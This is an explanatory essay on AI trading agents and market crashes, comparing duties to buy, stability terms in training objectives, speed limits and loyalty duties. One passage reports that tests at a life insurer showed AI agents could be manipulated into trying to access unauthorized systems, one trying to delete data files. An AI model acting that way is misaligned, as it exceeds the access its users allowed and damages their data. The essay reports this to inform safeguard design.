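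AI agents sometimes act in ways that resemble panic. Some of the agents that Anand and colleagues trained withdrew from a fund too readily after a few bad outcomes. Hall describes an image classifier that correctly recognized a panda, then became highly confident that it was a gibbon after researchers changed the picture too slightly for a person to notice. He asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly switch a trading model from buying to selling heavily. Tests will catch some of these failures but probably not all.

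A binding commitment can also ruin the firm that makes it. When Hall started trading in the 1990s, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was making large profits, and traders thought the answer to a losing position was to double it. LTCM almost collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. An agent that must buy more at every lower price does much the same. It needs a fixed maximum loss that its owner can afford, and somebody has to be able to stop it if it malfunctions.

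An agent locked into a duty can still have a kill switch if a simple fallback takes over when it is switched off. For example, the exchange could hold prepaid bids for 1,000 shares at each ten-cent step and leave them in the order book when someone switches off the AI model. But those bids don't need AI, and an exchange could have run them in the 1990s, so this is mostly an argument for binding any kind of software to such a duty. An AI agent could add to this minimum, for example by bidding for more shares when a fall in price looks temporary.

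### Five designs

The broker in the earlier example has 100,000 customers, each with an agent managing a $5,000 account. After an alarming headline, every agent decides to sell $1,000 of shares, for a total of $100 million.

| Design | Who pays | In a crisis | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent must buy | Every user | Many tiny purchases | Users have too little money |
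| A few paid firms must buy | Traders, through fees | The firms buy up to an agreed limit | The fall goes beyond the limit |
| A stability term in the training objective | The agent's owner, through lower profits | Depends on what the agent has learned | The agent learns the wrong lesson, or the owner weakens the term |
| No agent may amplify a fall | People who want to sell | Fewer sales, but no extra buyers | Sellers are trapped |
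| No duty, only halts and public backstops | Traders who have to wait, and the public | Trading stops, and a central bank may buy | Help comes too late |

#### A duty on every agent

If each agent had to keep 2% of its account in cash and spend it in a crash, the broker's customers would together buy $10 million of shares while selling $100 million. Each agent could more simply sell $900 of shares instead of $1,000, which would reduce the downward pressure on the price by the same amount without requiring a cash reserve.

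American regulators could require a governor in every new power plant because the equipment is cheap and plants often have spare capacity. A household's AI agent would have only the household's savings to draw on to meet a similar duty.

#### A duty on a few firms that are paid for it

A specialized firm can promise much more. Suppose one must buy 100,000 shares of the invented company for every ten cents the price falls, from $10 down to $9.00. It ends up with a million shares that cost $9.5 million. It borrows $8 million of this and keeps $1.5 million of its own money in reserve. With plausible but invented costs, the promise is fairly cheap:

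| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of $1.5 million | The firm could earn 10% elsewhere | $150,000 |
| Credit line of $8 million | Lenders charge 0.5% to keep it open | $40,000 |
| Loss of $500,000 in a crash | Once every five years | $100,000 |
| Total | | $290,000 |

If a million shares trade on each of 250 days, a charge of about 0.12 cents a share pays for this promise, or $11.60 for someone who trades 10,000 shares. With a quarter of the volume, the promise costs almost half a cent a share, so it is much harder to fund in small stocks. Even 0.12 cents is more than the SEC's new cap will let American exchanges charge most traders for access to a quote. Much of the money from those access fees already goes to maker rebates, so exchanges would need another source of funds.

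The promise covers only a 10% fall. If the price keeps falling to $7.74, the closing price in the 1987 example, the firm has stopped buying but still owns a million shares. Its loss is $1.76 million, more than its reserve. Regulators would need a plan for who takes over those shares, because otherwise the lenders will sell them into the crash.

#### A stability term in the training objective

Breeden's question about objective functions could lead to a reward such as

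*R* = *p* − *λqΔ*.

Here *p* is the agent's profit, *q* is the number of shares it buys (negative if it sells), *Δ* is the last price change, and *λ* sets how much stability matters. After a price fall, an agent gets a penalty for selling and a bonus for buying.

A good value for *λ* is hard to find. The dealer in the earlier crash example lost 35 cents on every share. If the price is falling in ten-cent steps, an agent facing that loss will buy only if *λ* is more than 3.5. But on a calm day, when the price moves by a cent, the same *λ* gives the agent a bonus of more than 3.5 cents for each share it trades against the move, while accepting another trader's quote costs it only about 2 cents. The agent will therefore trade against even meaningless small price moves, and its owner will lose money because the bonuses aren't real money. A deadband like the one in a governor would prevent this,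 for instance by giving no bonus until the price has moved by 1%.

The owner's incentives are a bigger problem. The owner receives the profit but not the bonus, so it wants *λ* to be as small as possible. Hall points out that capital moves to whichever traders perform best. If the term is voluntary, agents that give up profit for stability will manage less and less of the market.

A regulator could require every firm to include the same stability term in its agents' reward functions, but would struggle to check that they had. Some developers adjust a model by having people choose between pairs of its answers, and Hall notes that nobody knows exactly what reward function results. A stability term is therefore better as a firm's way of complying with a duty than as the duty itself.

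#### A ban on amplifying trades

A strict ban would stop the broker's $100 million of sales without anyone needing capital. But it would be dangerous for anyone with debts. The fund in the earlier example, with £48 million of bonds and £40 million of debt, needed to sell £8 million of bonds to get back within its limit. If a ban prevented that sale and prices fell another 5%, the fund's own money would drop to £5.6 million, and it would need to sell £17.6 million of bonds. An agent that expects a ban to start once prices have fallen 5% also has a good reason to sell when they have fallen 4%.

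A speed limit is a milder version that lets everyone sell but requires agents to spread out large sales and vary the levels at which their risk rules make them sell. Both measures reduced losses in Kohli's simulation, and neither requires anyone to buy.

Market makers would need an exemption for selling one asset to hedge another they have just bought, because dealers that can't hedge are less willing to bid, as happened in August 2015.

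#### Halts and public backstops without a duty

Someone still has to buy after a halt, and a central bank always can in its own currency, because it can create the money. In autumn 2022 the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts when pension funds' forced sales threatened the market. Hall mentions this intervention as a way to fight amplification after it has begun.

The Bank started buying five days after the government budget that set off the fall, whereas the plunge and recovery of 6 May 2010 took about half an hour. A central bank is also unlikely to rescue small companies' shares or crypto tokens, and funds that expect a rescue have a reason to borrow more.

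The kill switch that Breeden mentioned would be quicker, but it could remove bids along with sales. If agents running on a faulty model supply 40% of the bids in a market, stopping them all leaves only 60% of the usual bids to absorb any remaining sales. Some of the other traders would probably leave too.

### Loyalty to the user

A household's agent is supposed to work for the household. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that companies that develop or deploy consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare. Within the task the user has delegated, the companies would have to act in the user's best interests and disclose commercial ties that might influence the agent.

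Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act contains a similar duty. According to his office's summary of the bill, *AI AGENT Act*, agents with access to sensitive data must behave in a "fiduciary-like" manner, roughly as a trustee would. The bill was still a discussion draft in August 2026, two months after Warner proposed it.

Suppose a user has given an agent $5,000 that she needs for a house deposit in three months. A stabilizing duty requires the agent to put $500 into falling shares, which then fall by another 20%. She loses $100 so that strangers can sell at better prices. A loyal human adviser would not take that risk with her money without asking her.

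The draft bill might not prohibit a broker's agent from making stabilizing purchases at a customer's expense. As Genasci Smith and colleagues quote it, the bill bans conduct that benefits the agent's provider at the user's expense, and these purchases benefit other traders. But if an exchange paid the broker for these purchases, the broker would profit from the customer's loss, which is clearly the kind of conduct the bill is meant to ban.

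Users could agree to the duty in return for a fee. But Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, and an agent can't wait for an answer while the price is falling. The user would have to agree months earlier to a stated maximum loss, and it isn't clear whether that would count as consent under their proposal.

The objection that a duty to buy could make an agent betray its user does not apply to a firm that trades with its own money, because that firm has no user. The objection is a strong reason to place any such duty on these firms and not on households' agents.

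A speed limit is easier to reconcile with loyalty. If all 100,000 agents sell in the same minute, each customer might get $930 for shares that were worth $1,000 before the headline. If the broker spreads the sales over five days, each might get $970. No loyal agent would wait voluntarily, since its user does best by selling first. But most users are better off under a rule that makes everyone's agent wait, as long as the news doesn't get worse in the meantime. The rule would harm people who need their money that day, so the broker should let them sell first.

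### Traders who exploit a predictable buyer

Better-informed traders can exploit a firm that must buy at known prices. Someone who learns early that the invented company's shares are worth only $9.00 can sell the designated firm a million shares at an average of $9.50, making half a million dollars at the firm's expense.

A trader can also attack the limit without knowing anything about the company. Suppose a hedge fund borrows a million shares and sells them at an average of $9.50 to the designated firm, which stops buying at $9.00. Other people's forced sales then push the price down to $8.50. If the hedge fund can buy its shares back at that price, it makes $1 million. Speculators did something similar in September 1992, when Britain had committed to keeping the pound above a fixed rate against the German mark. The Bank of England bought pounds from them until the government gave up the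 commitment.

The exchange can make such an attack riskier by keeping each firm's limit secret and changing it from day to day. An attacker who doesn't know whether the firm will stop buying at $9.00 or $8.60 might run out of money before it does. Secrecy has a drawback, though, because sellers stay calm only if they believe somebody will keep buying. An exchange could publish the total amount firms have committed across all its stocks but not the amount available for each one.

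Buying on a regular schedule is a further weakness. Hall describes fast traders who detect a large investor's persistent orders and trade against them at first, then in the same direction. If a firm buys 1,000 shares every minute on the minute, these traders will buy just before it does. Their buying supports the price for a while but makes the duty more expensive. Random timing would make the firm's purchases harder to detect.

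Attackers might also deceive the agent. DIGIT reports a case from the FSB's work in which a life insurer found in tests that AI agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorized systems. One agent tried to delete data files. A false news story might persuade a stabilizing agent that a price fall was justified and that it should stop buying, so the minimum purchases should depend only on prices and fixed amounts.

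### Stabilizers that stop together

Stabilizing agents that share a limit could all withdraw from a market at once, much as German solar panels were set to switch off at the same frequency. Suppose ten firms share the duty in the invented company's stock, and each buys 10,000 shares for every ten cents the price falls. If all of them may stop at $9.00, their combined purchases could drop at that price from 100,000 shares per ten cents to zero.

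Instead, the exchange could give one firm a limit of $9.45, the next $9.35, and so on down to $8.55. Purchases would then shrink by a tenth at each step rather than stopping all at once. The firms' combined losses, counted when each reaches its own limit, would be about $541,000, which is about 8% more than the $500,000 they would lose if they all stopped at $9.00.

Different limits won't help if the firms all depend on something else. All ten might borrow from one bank, which could cancel their credit on the same afternoon. They might all hedge by selling the same futures contract, which would pass the fall on to the futures market. Or they might use the same AI model, and an error that stops one agent could stop them all. Simple prepaid bids would stay in place despite an error in the model, but regulators would have to check the lenders and hedges separately.

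### Falls that are justified

If bad news has lowered the value of the invented company's shares to $9.50, the price should fall to that level quickly. Suppose the duty makes the fall take ten minutes instead of one, and other investors buy 200,000 shares in that time at an average of 25 cents too much. They overpay by $50,000, on top of any loss to the designated firm. Sellers who had heard the news receive most of that money.

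This cost is limited, because a duty with a cap only slows the fall. For comparison, the fund that sold a million shares in the earlier crash example saved $350,000 because a rule capped the spread. But that fund was selling in a crash, and nobody can tell in the first minute whether a fall is a crash or a correction.

A wrong price is sometimes easier to recognize because there is a second price to compare it with, which is the closest a market can come to a grid's known frequency. In August 2015, funds traded far below the value of their holdings, and in October 2025, USDe lost its link to the dollar on a single exchange. A duty to buy only when there is such a gap would seldom delay a justified fall, since news about the asset should affect both prices.

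Such a duty would be narrow. It would not help when prices fall everywhere at once, and it requires an up-to-date outside price. Dealers close these gaps for profit unless something, such as a trading halt, prevents them, so it would be better to remove that obstacle before ordering anyone to buy.

### Small accounts and their brokers

Requiring every agent to hold a $10,000 reserve would stop anyone with only $5,000 from using an agent to trade. Exempting small accounts would avoid this, but their agents could still together sell $100 million of shares. Putting a speed limit on the broker instead would solve both problems, and complying with it would take no capital.

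A broker can only slow agents that it can recognize. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, an agent now typically logs in with its user's credentials and looks the same as the user. They want agents to carry credentials that identify the user, the company responsible and the limits of the agent's authority. Business Quarter likewise reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. Exchanges would also have to coordinate limits across brokers, since ten brokers that each release $20 million of sales a day together release $200 million.

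Speed limits and varied selling rules should come first among the duties. They need software and records but little headroom, and they would be easiest to adopt now, while few agents trade. They should also apply to simpler trading programs, or firms will avoid the duties by calling an agent something else.

A duty to buy can wait until agents supply many of a market's bids, because their withdrawal would do little damage before then. But regulators should announce early the conditions for imposing it. For example, they could require an exchange to appoint firms to buy a stock in a crash, and to charge traders for it, once agents have supplied a third of the bids near the stock's best price for three months.
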